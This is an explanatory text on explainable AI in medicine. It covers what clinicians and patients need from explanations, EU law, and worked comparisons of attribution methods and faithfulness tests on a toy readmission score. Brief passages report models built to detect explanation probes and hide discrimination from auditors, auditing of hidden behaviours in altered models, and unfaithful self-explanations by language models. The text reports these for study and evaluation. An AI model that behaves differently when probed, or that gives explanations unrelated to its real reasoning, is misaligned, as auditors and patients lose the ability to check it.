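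Developers may be slow to notice this. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their existing routine, while the experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. The interviews show how a developer could supply plenty of accurate information without answering any of a clinician's questions, though they are too few to show how common these views are.

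### First trust and later familiarity

Clinicians may need explanations less as they get to know a system. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. They concluded that explanations matter most for establishing trust at the start, and less once users have seen a tool's predictions come true. Participants thought explanations were most necessary for junior staff and in complicated cases. Many would consider an explanation optional for simple matters such as allocating a bed.

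The conclusion is plausible, but Rahman and colleagues interviewed people only once and did not follow them as they learned to use a tool. Eleven of the 14 participants had used decision support software, none of it driven by AI, and the other three had never used such software. The participants were mostly predicting how trust would develop, and the researchers interpreted those predictions using an existing model of trust.

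The interviews also included two scenarios in which two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same correct alert. In one, the first method's main factor was the vital sign that had set off the hospital's existing alarm, and the second method did not list that sign. The participants were not very concerned. Most said they would examine the patient after an alert anyway, and six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations.

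This attitude is sensible for a nurse who can check the patient in person, but not for an auditor, because when methods disagree, at least one may be misdescribing the model. Both scenarios also used correct predictions, so they can't show how clinicians would treat conflicting reasons for a false alarm.

### What patients want

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* contrasts what three users of the same kind of system need from an explanation. An endoscopist may need to see where the lesion is, and a pathologist may need traceable tissue evidence. A patient needs to hear in everyday language what the result means, how much to trust it, and whether any of the options have changed. The patient should also be able to tell the algorithm's estimate from the doctor's recommendation.

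Researchers have less evidence about which type of explanation patients prefer. A news summary from November 2026, *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence*, describes a study that compared physicians with people standing in for patients in a clinical scenario. Both groups valued explanations that gave causes and mechanisms, but the patient proxies were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals, which would fit the low score that Ketabi's radiologists gave counterfactuals. However, a University of Twente student thesis, *Assessing Doctor and Patient explanation and information needs of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, used a brain tumour scenario and found that patients preferred long descriptions of mechanisms while doctors preferred brief causal explanations. Neither result is strong enough to settle which format to use, and people imagining a diagnosis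 may want different explanations from people who have just received one. Choosing explanations by patient satisfaction is also risky, since Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that fluent explanations of wrong diagnoses mislead laypeople more than clinicians.

Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainable AI in healthcare* that many people want causal explanations, which the available methods often can't provide. The formula would have given the patient who scored 58 a score of 36 if their kidneys had been healthy. This doesn't establish that treating the kidneys would reduce the chance of returning to hospital by 22 percentage points, though a patient could easily hear it that way.

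Counterfactuals can help people find errors in their records, even without any claim about causes. For example, a patient who is told that the score would have been lower without an earlier admission, but who was never admitted, can point out that the record is wrong.

### Whether to require an explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made the best-known case against requiring explanations in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), arguing that current methods are too unreliable to guide decisions about individual patients. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not which features in those parts mattered. Doctors have to guess, and they tend to assume the model used the same features they would have. Medicine also relies on drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because trials have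 shown that they work. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore wanted hospitals to rely on thorough validation, both on the developer's own data and on data from elsewhere. They still thought explanations could help developers and auditors examine a model's general behaviour.

People who favour requiring explanations reply that validation measures a model's average performance, while a doctor has to deal with one patient. If the doctor's diagnosis conflicts with an unexplained output, the doctor can only compare their own track record with the model's. In the survey by Ketabi and colleagues, 26 of the 46 respondents said they would examine the model's explanation in this situation. This argument holds only if the explanation is faithful, because an unfaithful one would give the doctor a reason to accept or reject the output that is unrelated to how the model reached it.

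The pneumonia project is a better argument for requiring explanations, specifically ones that cover all patients. Its neural networks did well on patients outside the training data because those patients had received the same treatment as the patients in it. Data from another hospital might not have exposed the problem if that hospital also sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. A trial in which doctors acted on the predictions could have exposed it, but only by putting patients at risk. The team found the problem before anyone used the model, by reading rules that applied to all patients.

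This supports requiring global explanations from developers before a hospital adopts a system, but not requiring an explanation beside every output, which is the requirement Ghassemi and colleagues had most reason to fear. A panel of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) recommended explainability in its guidance on AI-based biomarkers but didn't require it. That leaves developers free to omit global explanations as well, which seems too lenient for a system whose validation data may share the faults of its training data.

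### What EU law gives patients

Two European Union laws give people a right to an explanation in some circumstances. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind a decision if a computer made it alone and it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that a company must explain intelligibly how it used the person's data, and that handing over a complicated formula doesn't satisfy this right. It may be enough for the company to give a counterfactual, describing how different data would have changed the result.

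This rule probably doesn't apply to a hospital where a nurse reviews every score before deciding whom to call. It could still apply if the nurse follows the score almost automatically, because the Court ruled in 2023 that a score can itself count as the decision when someone else relies on it heavily.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that people make with AI assistance. Someone who believes that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the system must be on the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. That list includes triaging emergency patients and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for healthcare services. Most diagnostic software is not on the list,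 because the Act classes it as high-risk separately, through medical device law. A patient whose scan was read with the help of AI may therefore have no claim under Article 86.

The Act as passed in 2024 made Article 86 applicable from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk category, so a hospital needs to check the amended dates for its own type of system. Neither law specifies what a meaningful explanation must contain in clinical practice.

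A law student's article in the *Michigan Law Review*, *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026), proposes a more modest rule for the United States. Doctors would have to tell patients when AI played a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision, but would not have to explain how the system works. A hospital could comply even if nobody could explain the model, and the disclosure would give patients a reason to ask further questions.

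### A specification for the readmission model

A team can put these choices on one page before it computes anything. The last column matters most, because an explanation that couldn't affect a decision isn't worth the reader's time.

One explanation is enough for all the patients on the telephone list. They all have an earlier admission and poor kidney function, so a nurse who saw those reasons beside every name would soon stop reading them. The discharging doctor sees patients with every possible score and needs an explanation for each patient. Since the model has only three features, each explanation can include all of them and still be short.

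| Audience | Question | Scope | Format | Decision the explanation should change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | What has the model learned, and does any of it look wrong? | Global, then local for surprising cases | Every feature and combination, with its points | Whether to correct the data or the model before release |
| Validators: the hospital's safety committee and outside auditors | Does any feature without medical bearing affect who gets a call? | Global and cohort | Written report with scores for each group of patients, at the current threshold and any proposed one | Whether to approve the model, and whether to allow a new threshold |
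| Discharging doctor | What has this score counted, and what has it missed? | Local | Up to three features in clinical words, largest first | Whether to add this patient to the telephone list or remove them, and what to treat before discharge |
| Nurse making the calls | What do the patients on this list have in common? | Global | One sentence at the top of the list | What to ask about first |
| Patient | Why did the hospital call me, or not, and is my record right? | Local | Two or three plain sentences that separate the score from the staff's decision | Whether to accept follow-up, correct the record or contest the decision |

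## Choosing a method and computing the explanation

Once a hospital knows who needs an explanation and for what decision, it has to choose a method and run it. The methods differ in what they calculate, how much access to the model they need and how much computation they take, and each can mislead people in its own way. The readmission model is small enough that most of the methods can be tried on it by hand.

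### Shapley values

The patient with all three features scored 58, and a patient with none of them scores 10. SHAP divides the 48-point difference using Shapley values, which come from the part of game theory that deals with sharing a payoff among cooperating players. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

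φ(j) = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

Here φ(j) is the credit for feature j, n is the number of features, S is a set of features that doesn't include j, and s is the size of S. v(S) is the model's output given only the features in S. The second bracket is the change in output from adding j to S, and the first is the weight given to that change. Summing the weighted changes over every possible S gives j's average effect across all the orders in which the features could be added.

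For the earlier admission (A), there are four possible sets. Using a baseline of zeros, so that a missing feature counts as 0, the calculation is:

| Features already present | Score without A | Score with A | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 30 | 20 | 1/3 |
| B | 20 | 52 | 32 | 1/6 |
| C | 16 | 36 | 20 | 1/6 |
| B and C | 26 | 58 | 32 | 1/3 |

The weighted sum is 26. The same procedure gives 16 for poor kidney function (B) and 6 for the portable scanner (C), and the three credits add up to 48. A and B each get 6 of the 12 points that they earn together, because A arrives before B in half of the orders and after it in the other half. (Some variants, such as Shapley-Taylor interactions, report the shared points separately.)

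The 26 is a share of the credit, but a doctor could easily misread it as the amount the score would drop if the patient had never been admitted. That drop would be 32.

Popoola and Sheppard list four properties that Shapley values satisfy. The credits add up to the total, two features that always have the same effect get the same credit, a feature that never changes v gets no credit, and the credits for the sum of two models are the sums of their credits. These properties make the division fair for a given v, but they don't determine v. Popoola and Sheppard define v(S) as the model's average output over people who share the known features, instead of using zeros for the unknown ones. If half the hospital's patients have each feature and the features are unrelated, the average score is 31 and the credits become 14.5, 9.5 and 3. Using averages compares the patient with a typical patient instead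 of the healthiest kind.

Averages can also give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Suppose the hospital deletes the scanner term from the formula, but patients with earlier admissions are still more likely to have portable X-rays. Knowing that a patient had a portable X-ray then raises the expected score, so the scanner still gets some credit. Many programs avoid this by filling in missing features from randomly chosen patients, but that can create impossible cases, such as a pregnant man.

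SHAP needs only a model's inputs and outputs, but the number of feature sets doubles with each extra feature. With 20 features there are more than a million sets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. Popoola and Sheppard describe FastSHAP, which trains a second network to predict the credits directly. This saves time for each patient, but the second network can also be wrong.

### Surrogates

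To build its surrogate, LIME makes many altered copies of the case and runs the original model on each. It then fits a weighted sum of the features to the model's outputs, prioritizing accuracy on the copies closest to the original case. The weights in that sum are the explanation. For an image, LIME makes the copies by dividing the picture into regions and hiding different combinations of them.

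The weights depend on how wide a neighbourhood LIME uses. If it counts only the patient and the three copies with one feature removed, the weights are 32 for the earlier admission, 22 for the kidneys and 6 for the scanner. If it counts all eight kinds of patient equally, they are 26, 16 and 6. Neither result is a mistake, because the earlier admission and the kidneys reinforce each other, and no simple sum can describe that for all eight kinds of patient. But a developer who wanted the earlier admission to look less important could choose the wider neighbourhood without lying. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) makes this argument about local post hoc explanations in general, and warns that the person affected could not detect the choice.

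Developers can also make explanations deliberately misleading. Popoola and Sheppard cite several demonstrations in which researchers made SHAP and LIME hide discrimination. One technique exploits the altered copies, which often look unlike real people. The developer builds a model that detects the copies and treats them fairly while discriminating against real applicants.

For a global surrogate, developers often use a decision tree and judge it by its fidelity, or how often it gives the same output as the original model. A tree with two questions, about the earlier admission and the kidneys, reproduces every decision the readmission model makes at a threshold of 40, so its fidelity is 100 percent even though it leaves out the scanner. At a threshold of 35, the tree would miss the patients who make the list only because of the scanner. Because a surrogate can match every output and still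 omit part of the calculation, a hospital that uses one should recheck it whenever the threshold or the mix of patients changes.

### Gradients and Grad-CAM

Software with access to a network's weights can calculate the gradients for every pixel of an image in one backward pass, so gradient explanations take the least computation of any kind for images.

Gradients can be small even for features that mattered a lot. If a network gives a 99.9 percent probability that a slide shows a tumour, small changes to the tumour hardly move that probability. Integrated Gradients reduces this problem by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image. If we treat the readmission features as numbers that can take any value from 0 to 1, the plain gradients for our patient are 32, 22 and 6. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives 26, 16 and 6, the same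 as the Shapley values. Both sets of values would change with a different baseline.

Grad-CAM works with larger features than pixels. A late layer of an image network contains many feature maps, each a coarse grid that records where the network detected some pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each map to get its weight, adds up the weighted maps, discards negative values and stretches the result over the image. A common type of network reduces an image 224 pixels wide to a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels across, and the heatmap is less precise than its smooth colours make it look.

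Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows a picture of a dog with two saliency maps from the same network, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same, so neither explains its label. Rudin complains that researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, which hides this problem. A radiology department can easily check for it by generating a map for a diagnosis the patient clearly doesn't have and comparing it with the map for the network's actual diagnosis.

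Pathology slides are so large that software usually cuts them into patches and combines the results, often with attention weights. The model already computes these weights when it makes a prediction, whereas Innani and colleagues report that more exact methods, including Integrated Gradients, often take hours per slide. They think this is why most researchers use the rougher attention maps.

### Occlusion

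Occlusion covers part of the input and measures how much the output changes. It works with any model and, unlike a gradient, shows the effect of a real change to the input. Innani and colleagues therefore recommend using it to check whether a region marked by another method influences the output.

Removing the readmission features one at a time lowers the score by 32, 22 and 6. These drops add up to 60, more than the 48 points to explain, because the 12 shared points disappear whether A or B is removed. When two features can substitute for each other, the drops can add up to too little. If either lung alone is enough for a network to predict pneumonia, covering one lung changes nothing and both can look irrelevant. RISE, a related method, hides random combinations of regions and averages the results, which helps with this problem but takes thousands of runs per slide.

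Covering a region with a black square can be misleading, because real tissue contains no black squares and a network may react to the square instead of the missing tissue. Innani and colleagues suggest blurring the region or filling it in from the surrounding tissue.

The following table compares the results for the patient who scored 58:

| Method | Earlier admission | Poor kidney function | Portable scanner | Total |
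|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, baseline of zeros | 26 | 16 | 6 | 48 |
| Shapley values, average patient as baseline | 14.5 | 9.5 | 3 | 27 |
| LIME, nearest copies only | 32 | 22 | 6 | 60 |
| LIME, all eight kinds of patient | 26 | 16 | 6 | 48 |
| Gradients | 32 | 22 | 6 | 60 |
| Integrated Gradients, from zeros | 26 | 16 | 6 | 48 |
| Occlusion | 32 | 22 | 6 | 60 |

All seven rows correctly describe the same formula, so a reader can't interpret "earlier admission: 26" unless the display also names the method and baseline.

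### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual method searches for the smallest change to a case that would change the decision. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, quote the formula that introduced the idea to explainable AI in 2017. The method looks for a new case x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the original case, f(x′) is the model's output for the new one, y′ is the output wanted, and d measures how different the two cases are. Raising λ forces the output closer to y′, even if that takes a bigger change to the case.

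To take our patient off the telephone list, the search has to find a change that lowers the score from 58 to 40 or less. Changing one feature gives three candidates. The score is 26 without the earlier admission, 36 with healthy kidneys, and 52 with an ordinary scanner. The first two are low enough, and they tie if d counts changed features.

The patient can't undo an admission. State and colleagues let the user rule out such changes by adding constraints, which leaves only kidney function to change. Doctors can sometimes restore kidney function after a sudden injury but rarely in chronic disease, so many patients have no counterfactual they could act on. In that case the software should report that it found none, instead of returning one the patient can't act on. The patient may not want one anyway, since a lower score would mean losing the telephone call. Counterfactuals are more helpful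 to people who have been refused something.

They can also expose a spurious feature. Suppose a patient makes the list at a threshold of 35 only because of the scanner. The smallest change that would reverse the decision, and the only one possible without altering the past, would be to use a different scanner, so an auditor would see at once that something was wrong.

The reverse question is which features are enough to settle the decision, whatever values the others take. State and colleagues call the smallest such set a sufficient reason. For our patient, it is the earlier admission and the kidneys, which together guarantee a score of at least 52. A nurse might find this more helpful than a list of points. Computing a sufficient reason exactly requires a model that software can analyze logically, such as a decision tree. If the tree is a surrogate for another model, its answers are trustworthy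 only where the two models agree.

### Similar cases and prototypes

Pathologists often compare a difficult slide with ones they remember, and software can make a similar comparison. A network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and the software finds the training images whose embeddings are closest to the new slide's. A prototype is a case chosen to represent a group. The hospital needs the embeddings and permission to show the old cases, but the search is fast.

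Innani and colleagues recommend these methods for finding outputs that a person should review. If the nearest training cases have conflicting diagnoses, the network hasn't learned a consistent pattern for that kind of slide. If no training case is close, the slide is unlike any in the training data. The distance that counts as close differs between hospitals and scanners, so each site has to set its own limit.

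The network may not measure similarity the way the pathologist does. Two slides may have close embeddings because the same laboratory stained them, while the pathologist sees cribriform glands in both and assumes that the embeddings are close for that reason. The readmission model is an extreme case because it treats any two patients with the same three features as identical, even if one is recovering from a hip replacement and the other has heart failure.

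### Concepts

Concept-based methods describe a network's behaviour in terms that doctors already use. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) does this for an already trained network. To test whether necrosis affects the network's cancer grade, a researcher collects patches that contain necrosis and others that don't, and records the network's internal activity for each. A simple classifier then finds the direction in that activity that best separates the two groups. For each of many slides, the researcher calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the score for high-grade cancer. If it would for 80 out of 100 slides, the TCAV score is 0.8.

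TCAV needs the network's internals and a labelled set of examples for every concept, so it can't detect a concept that nobody thought to test. It also assumes that one direction corresponds to one concept, but *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. Hewitt found one direction that pushed a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. Two other directions each produced one task, but their sum produced an unrelated one. Hewitt did not test TCAV, which takes only small steps and is mostly used on image networks, so these results are a reason for caution but don't refute it.

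A concept bottleneck model has the concepts built in, so a pathologist who sees that it has missed the necrosis can correct the score for that concept and get a new answer immediately. However, developers have to plan for this before training, and specialists have to label the concepts, which is expensive, and they often disagree. The model still uses an ordinary, unreadable network to get from the image to the concepts. The scores can also carry hidden information. For example, a necrosis score of 0.62 instead of 0.58 may give the final step information about the cancer that has nothing to do with necrosis.

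### Small trees and additive models

If the model is readable, there is no need to compute a separate explanation. In a small decision tree, the explanation for a case is its path through the tree, such as "earlier admission, then poor kidney function, so call".

An additive model calculates a separate score for each feature and adds them up:

score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

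Each f is a curve that developers can plot, for example to show how risk rises with age. The optional two-feature terms capture the joint effects of pairs of features. The readmission formula is a model of this kind, with three single-feature terms and one two-feature term. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a popular version, builds the curves from many small decision trees.

Such models are less readable than they sound. Koike (2026) points out in *BAM* that the curves are often so jagged that nobody can check them against medical knowledge. The usual software also includes up to five times as many pairs as there are features, so a model with 13 features may come with 65 pair charts. Koike's alternative allows only pairs and restricts each one to a single smooth hill or valley. A three-part model of Titanic survival fits in one figure, and the first part shows that women in first class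 were more likely to live.

Readable rules can still be wrong about the world, as the asthma rule was. *FlagGAM* (2026) describes an additive model built from rules. It warns that the rules may reflect bias or measurement errors, and that specialists should check them before anyone uses them as diagnostic thresholds.

### Reading a network's internals

In mechanistic analysis, a researcher picks a part of the network, records which inputs activate it, traces its connections, and switches it off to see how the output changes. This requires access to the network's weights and a lot of expert or automated work.

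A neuron is a unit in a network that combines its inputs into a single number. Anthropic (2023) considered neurons a poor choice to study, even though they are the obvious one, because many respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image network responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading theory was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so unrelated concepts share neurons. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to re-express the first network's activity as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The drawback is that researchers then study a substitute for the original network.

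In 2026 several groups argued that this detour had been unnecessary. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons gave descriptions as compact as sparse autoencoders did. In October, Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimating that about 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in one language model have one main job. About 7 percent more had two related jobs. Cammarata thinks that most neurons that seem to mix unrelated ideas began with one idea and expanded from it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself".

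Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as one job. A follow-up from the same company has firmer measurements, again on a single model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of neurons and gave them to a second model. Using these descriptions, the second model distinguished passages a neuron would respond to from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

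In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a small Llama model responds to questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, since the program is called John the Ripper, but the connection is hard to see from the questions alone. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

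Even if every neuron had a clear label, an explanation would have to leave nearly all of them out, because a doctor who asks why a model gave a diagnosis can't use a list of thousands of labels. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each step to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Across the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, although the share of neurons needed fell. This is consistent with Cammarata, since a machine can have a huge number of parts that are each easy to understand.

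For now, mechanistic analysis is more useful to developers and auditors than to clinicians. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in altered models. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained for the purpose. Most of this work is on language models, so it isn't clear how much applies to a network that analyses X-rays.

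### Explanations written by language models

A team can ask a language model to explain its own answer. This takes almost no work and needs no special access, but Bolla and colleagues found that deleting a concept cited in the explanation usually left the answer unchanged. A team should therefore treat such explanations as suggestions to test. Innani and colleagues note that vision-language models, which handle both images and text, mostly describe what is in a slide, not which features led to a particular prediction.

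Alternatively, a language model can put another method's results into words. Paterakis and colleagues propose an agent that runs explanation tools and writes up the results differently for domain experts, data analysts and data scientists. This is safer because the reasons come from a calculation that someone can check. For the readmission model, the agent would receive the credits of 26, 16 and 6, along with the baseline and a description of the reader.

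It could still make errors when writing them up. It might leave out the scanner because no doctor would consider it a reason, or turn the 16 points for the kidneys into a claim that treating the kidneys will lower the risk. A hospital can catch the first kind of error automatically by checking that the text contains every feature and number in the calculation and no others. The second kind is harder for software to detect, so a fixed, clinician-approved template may be better for a model with three features.

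### Whether to use a readable model instead

Rudin argues that developers should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. She defines a black box as a model that is either too complicated to understand or a trade secret. Her central claim is that a completely faithful explanation would have to be the model itself. If an explanation agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which people those are.

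Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a secret scoring system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped predict them, and alleged that the scores depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which correlate with it, so ProPublica's model could have matched the scores while calculating them differently.

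Secrecy caused other problems. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. It also needs more than 130 entries for each person, so if clerks mistype 1 percent of them, over half the forms will contain an error. A readable three-rule model that uses only age and past crimes predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did.

The argument about faithfulness is stronger against surrogates than against other post hoc methods. For example, "Without the earlier admission, this score would be 26" is exactly true of the readmission model, though it doesn't describe the whole model. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) goes further and claims that post hoc methods have no formal connection to the model they explain. That is wrong about gradients, which are calculated from the network's own weights. These methods give true but partial information, which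 misleads people who treat it as complete.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) adds that human experts' explanations don't reproduce their real reasoning either, and that people rely on them anyway. It cites an experiment in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions with heatmaps than with the AI system's unexplained output. This shows that a post hoc explanation can be better than none, but it doesn't answer Rudin, who would compare the heatmaps with a readable model.

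Performance is the more serious objection. If a black box detects more cancers, patients may die because the hospital chose a model it could read. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least as a general rule. On a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by no more than 1 percent on the same data. Reading the models revealed errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

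Recent evidence mostly supports Rudin for tables of meaningful features, such as age and blood pressure. Koike compared an EBM with XGBoost, a leading black-box method, on six datasets. The EBM did as well or slightly better on four and worse on two. The biggest gap was in predicting hourly bike rentals, where the typical error was 49 for the EBM and 41 for XGBoost. Koike used default settings for both, and careful tuning might change which does better. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a readable neural network for tables that matched XGBoost on two datasets and did slightly worse on another. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) adds that additive models do particularly well on small datasets, which are common in medicine.

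The trade-off reappears when people want a model simple enough to read. On the bike data, leaving out all pairs of features roughly doubled the EBM's error, to 100. Koike's simpler model, with 15 smooth hills and valleys, had an error of 66. A team that calls its model both readable and accurate should therefore report the accuracy of the version people will read.

Unlike tabular data, images have no short list of features to add up, because a single pixel means nothing, and Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains there. Concept bottleneck models are the nearest alternative, but only their last step is readable. A hospital working with a table of patient records should make the developer show that a black box's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. For scans and slides, it will usually have to accept a neural network and test the explanations carefully.

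### From question to method

A team building its own model from tabular data should first train a small tree or an additive model alongside the best black box it can make. It should compare them on data from another hospital, using a measure tied to the decision that matters, such as how many of the patients who later returned would have got a call. If the difference wouldn't change many decisions, the team can use the readable model and skip most of the methods above.

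Otherwise, the choice depends on the question, the type of data and the access available:

| Question | Data | With access to the internals | With inputs and outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which part of the image affected the output? | Images | Grad-CAM, or attention for whole slides | Occlusion, RISE or LIME |
| How much did each feature count in this case? | Tables | Shapley values, using a fast version for the model type | Shapley values estimated from a sample |
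| How much did each region count in this case? | Images | Integrated Gradients | RISE |
| Does this feature or region really influence the output? | Any | Occlusion | Occlusion |
| Does the model respond to a particular medical concept? | Images | TCAV, or a concept bottleneck model if the team can retrain | None that is reliable |
| What would change the decision? | Tables | Counterfactual search with constraints | The same search, using repeated queries |
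| Has the model seen cases like this one? | Images | Nearest cases by embedding | None, unless the vendor supplies them |
| How does the model treat patients in general? | Tables | The model itself, if readable | A surrogate tree, with its fidelity |
| Which internal parts produce this behaviour? | Mostly text | Mechanistic analysis | None |

One method is rarely enough. Innani and colleagues recommend reporting at least one gradient-based method and one based on changing the input, and describing where they disagree. Two methods that share a mechanism may fail for the same reason, so agreement between them is much weaker evidence. A hospital buying a product should read the last column before signing the contract, because it can't add access to the internals afterwards.

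The hospital with the readmission formula has the easiest case, because its auditors can read the four terms directly. Its doctors don't need Shapley values either. The display can show 20 points for the earlier admission, 10 for the kidneys, 12 for having both and 6 for the scanner, plus the 10 that every patient starts with. This is as short as a list of Shapley credits, and it shows the interaction, which the credits of 26 and 16 don't show.

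## Testing the explanation against the model

Clinicians can usually tell whether a reason is medically sound, but seldom whether the model used it. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a network that recognises a car partly by the road under it. A heatmap that highlights the road describes this network correctly, but would score badly against a person's outline of the car. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Most clinicians would approve the flattering note about the readmission score of 58, although it leaves out the scanner.

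A team has to test an explanation against the model before showing it to experts. Otherwise, when a pathologist objects to a heatmap, the team won't know whether the network relied on the wrong tissue or the heatmap misrepresents what the network relied on, and these faults need different fixes.

### Deleting single features

The simplest test is to delete one feature at a time, as occlusion does. For the patient who scored 58, setting A (the earlier admission), B (poor kidney function) or C (the portable scanner) to zero lowers the score by 32, 22 or 6 points, respectively. The Shapley values from the same baseline were 26, 16 and 6. The ranking is the same, but the drops for A and B are larger than their Shapley values because deleting either one removes the whole 12-point interaction between them, which the Shapley values split. A developer who expected the drops to equal the Shapley values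 would reject a correct explanation.

A fairer test also deletes features in combination. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe a measure called infidelity, which is the average squared difference between the change an attribution predicts and the change that occurs. The table compares the real drops with those predicted by adding up the Shapley values, and by adding up the three single-deletion drops:

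| Features deleted | Real drop | Predicted by Shapley values | Predicted by single deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 26 | 32 |
| B | 22 | 16 | 22 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A and B | 42 | 42 | 54 |
| A and C | 38 | 32 | 38 |
| B and C | 28 | 22 | 28 |
| All three | 48 | 48 | 60 |

If the team tests only the first three rows, the Shapley values have an infidelity of 24 and the single deletions have a perfect 0. Over all seven rows, the Shapley values do better, with an infidelity of about 21 against 41 for the single deletions. Which explanation scores better depends on the deletions tested, so an infidelity score means little unless the team reports them.

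Deleting features can also show what an explanation omits. The team keeps only the features the explanation mentions and deletes the rest. With only A and B, the patient scores 52, so the flattering explanation leaves 6 points unaccounted for.

### Deletion and insertion curves

An image has too many pixels to delete in every combination. Petsiuk and colleagues instead delete them in order, starting with the ones the heatmap ranks highest, and plot the network's probability for its diagnosis as the pixels disappear. If the ranking is right, the curve falls quickly and the area under it is small. An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the pixels in the same order, so it should rise quickly and have a large area under it.

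For the readmission patient, deleting A, then B, then C lowers the score from 58 to 26, 16 and 10. The reverse order gives 52, 30 and 10. The curves' average heights are about 25 and 39 respectively, so the test correctly rates the first order as better. But the test uses only the order of the features. An explanation that gave the earlier admission 46 points and the other two features 1 point each would produce the same curves as the Shapley values, as long as it broke the tie by ranking the kidneys second.

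These curves are still in common use. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) deletes pixels in 100 steps and replaces them with the average colour of the training images. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get one score. It repeats the test with different ways of altering the image because the settings can affect the result.

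As with occlusion, the main weakness is that the network may be reacting to a strange picture instead of to the missing evidence. The probability can also rise for the wrong reason. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if the inserted pixels form an oval on a plain background, the network may classify it as a balloon. They therefore insert pixels into a blurred image to avoid creating sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good network can often infer what a small blur hides.

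Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran the deletion test on more than 15 explanation methods, using over 2,000 photographs, and found that the ranking of the methods changed depending on what replaced the deleted pixels. They also proved that this happens with the simplest models. For example, a score might add 1 point per year of age and 20 points for diabetes. For a 60-year-old patient with diabetes, replacing each feature with zero lowers the score by 60 points for age and 20 for diabetes, so age ranks first. Adding a little random noise to each feature instead changes the score in proportion to the feature's weight, so diabetes ranks first.

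Insertion gave much steadier rankings, but Picard and colleagues found that 80 percent of its score came from images very unlike real ones, so the steadiness is poor evidence that the test works. None of the existing pixel replacements they tried both removed the information and kept the image realistic. A team can at least run the test with two replacements and compare each result with the result for a random pixel order. Unless the heatmap's top pixels matter more than random ones with both replacements, the team has no reason to trust the heatmap.

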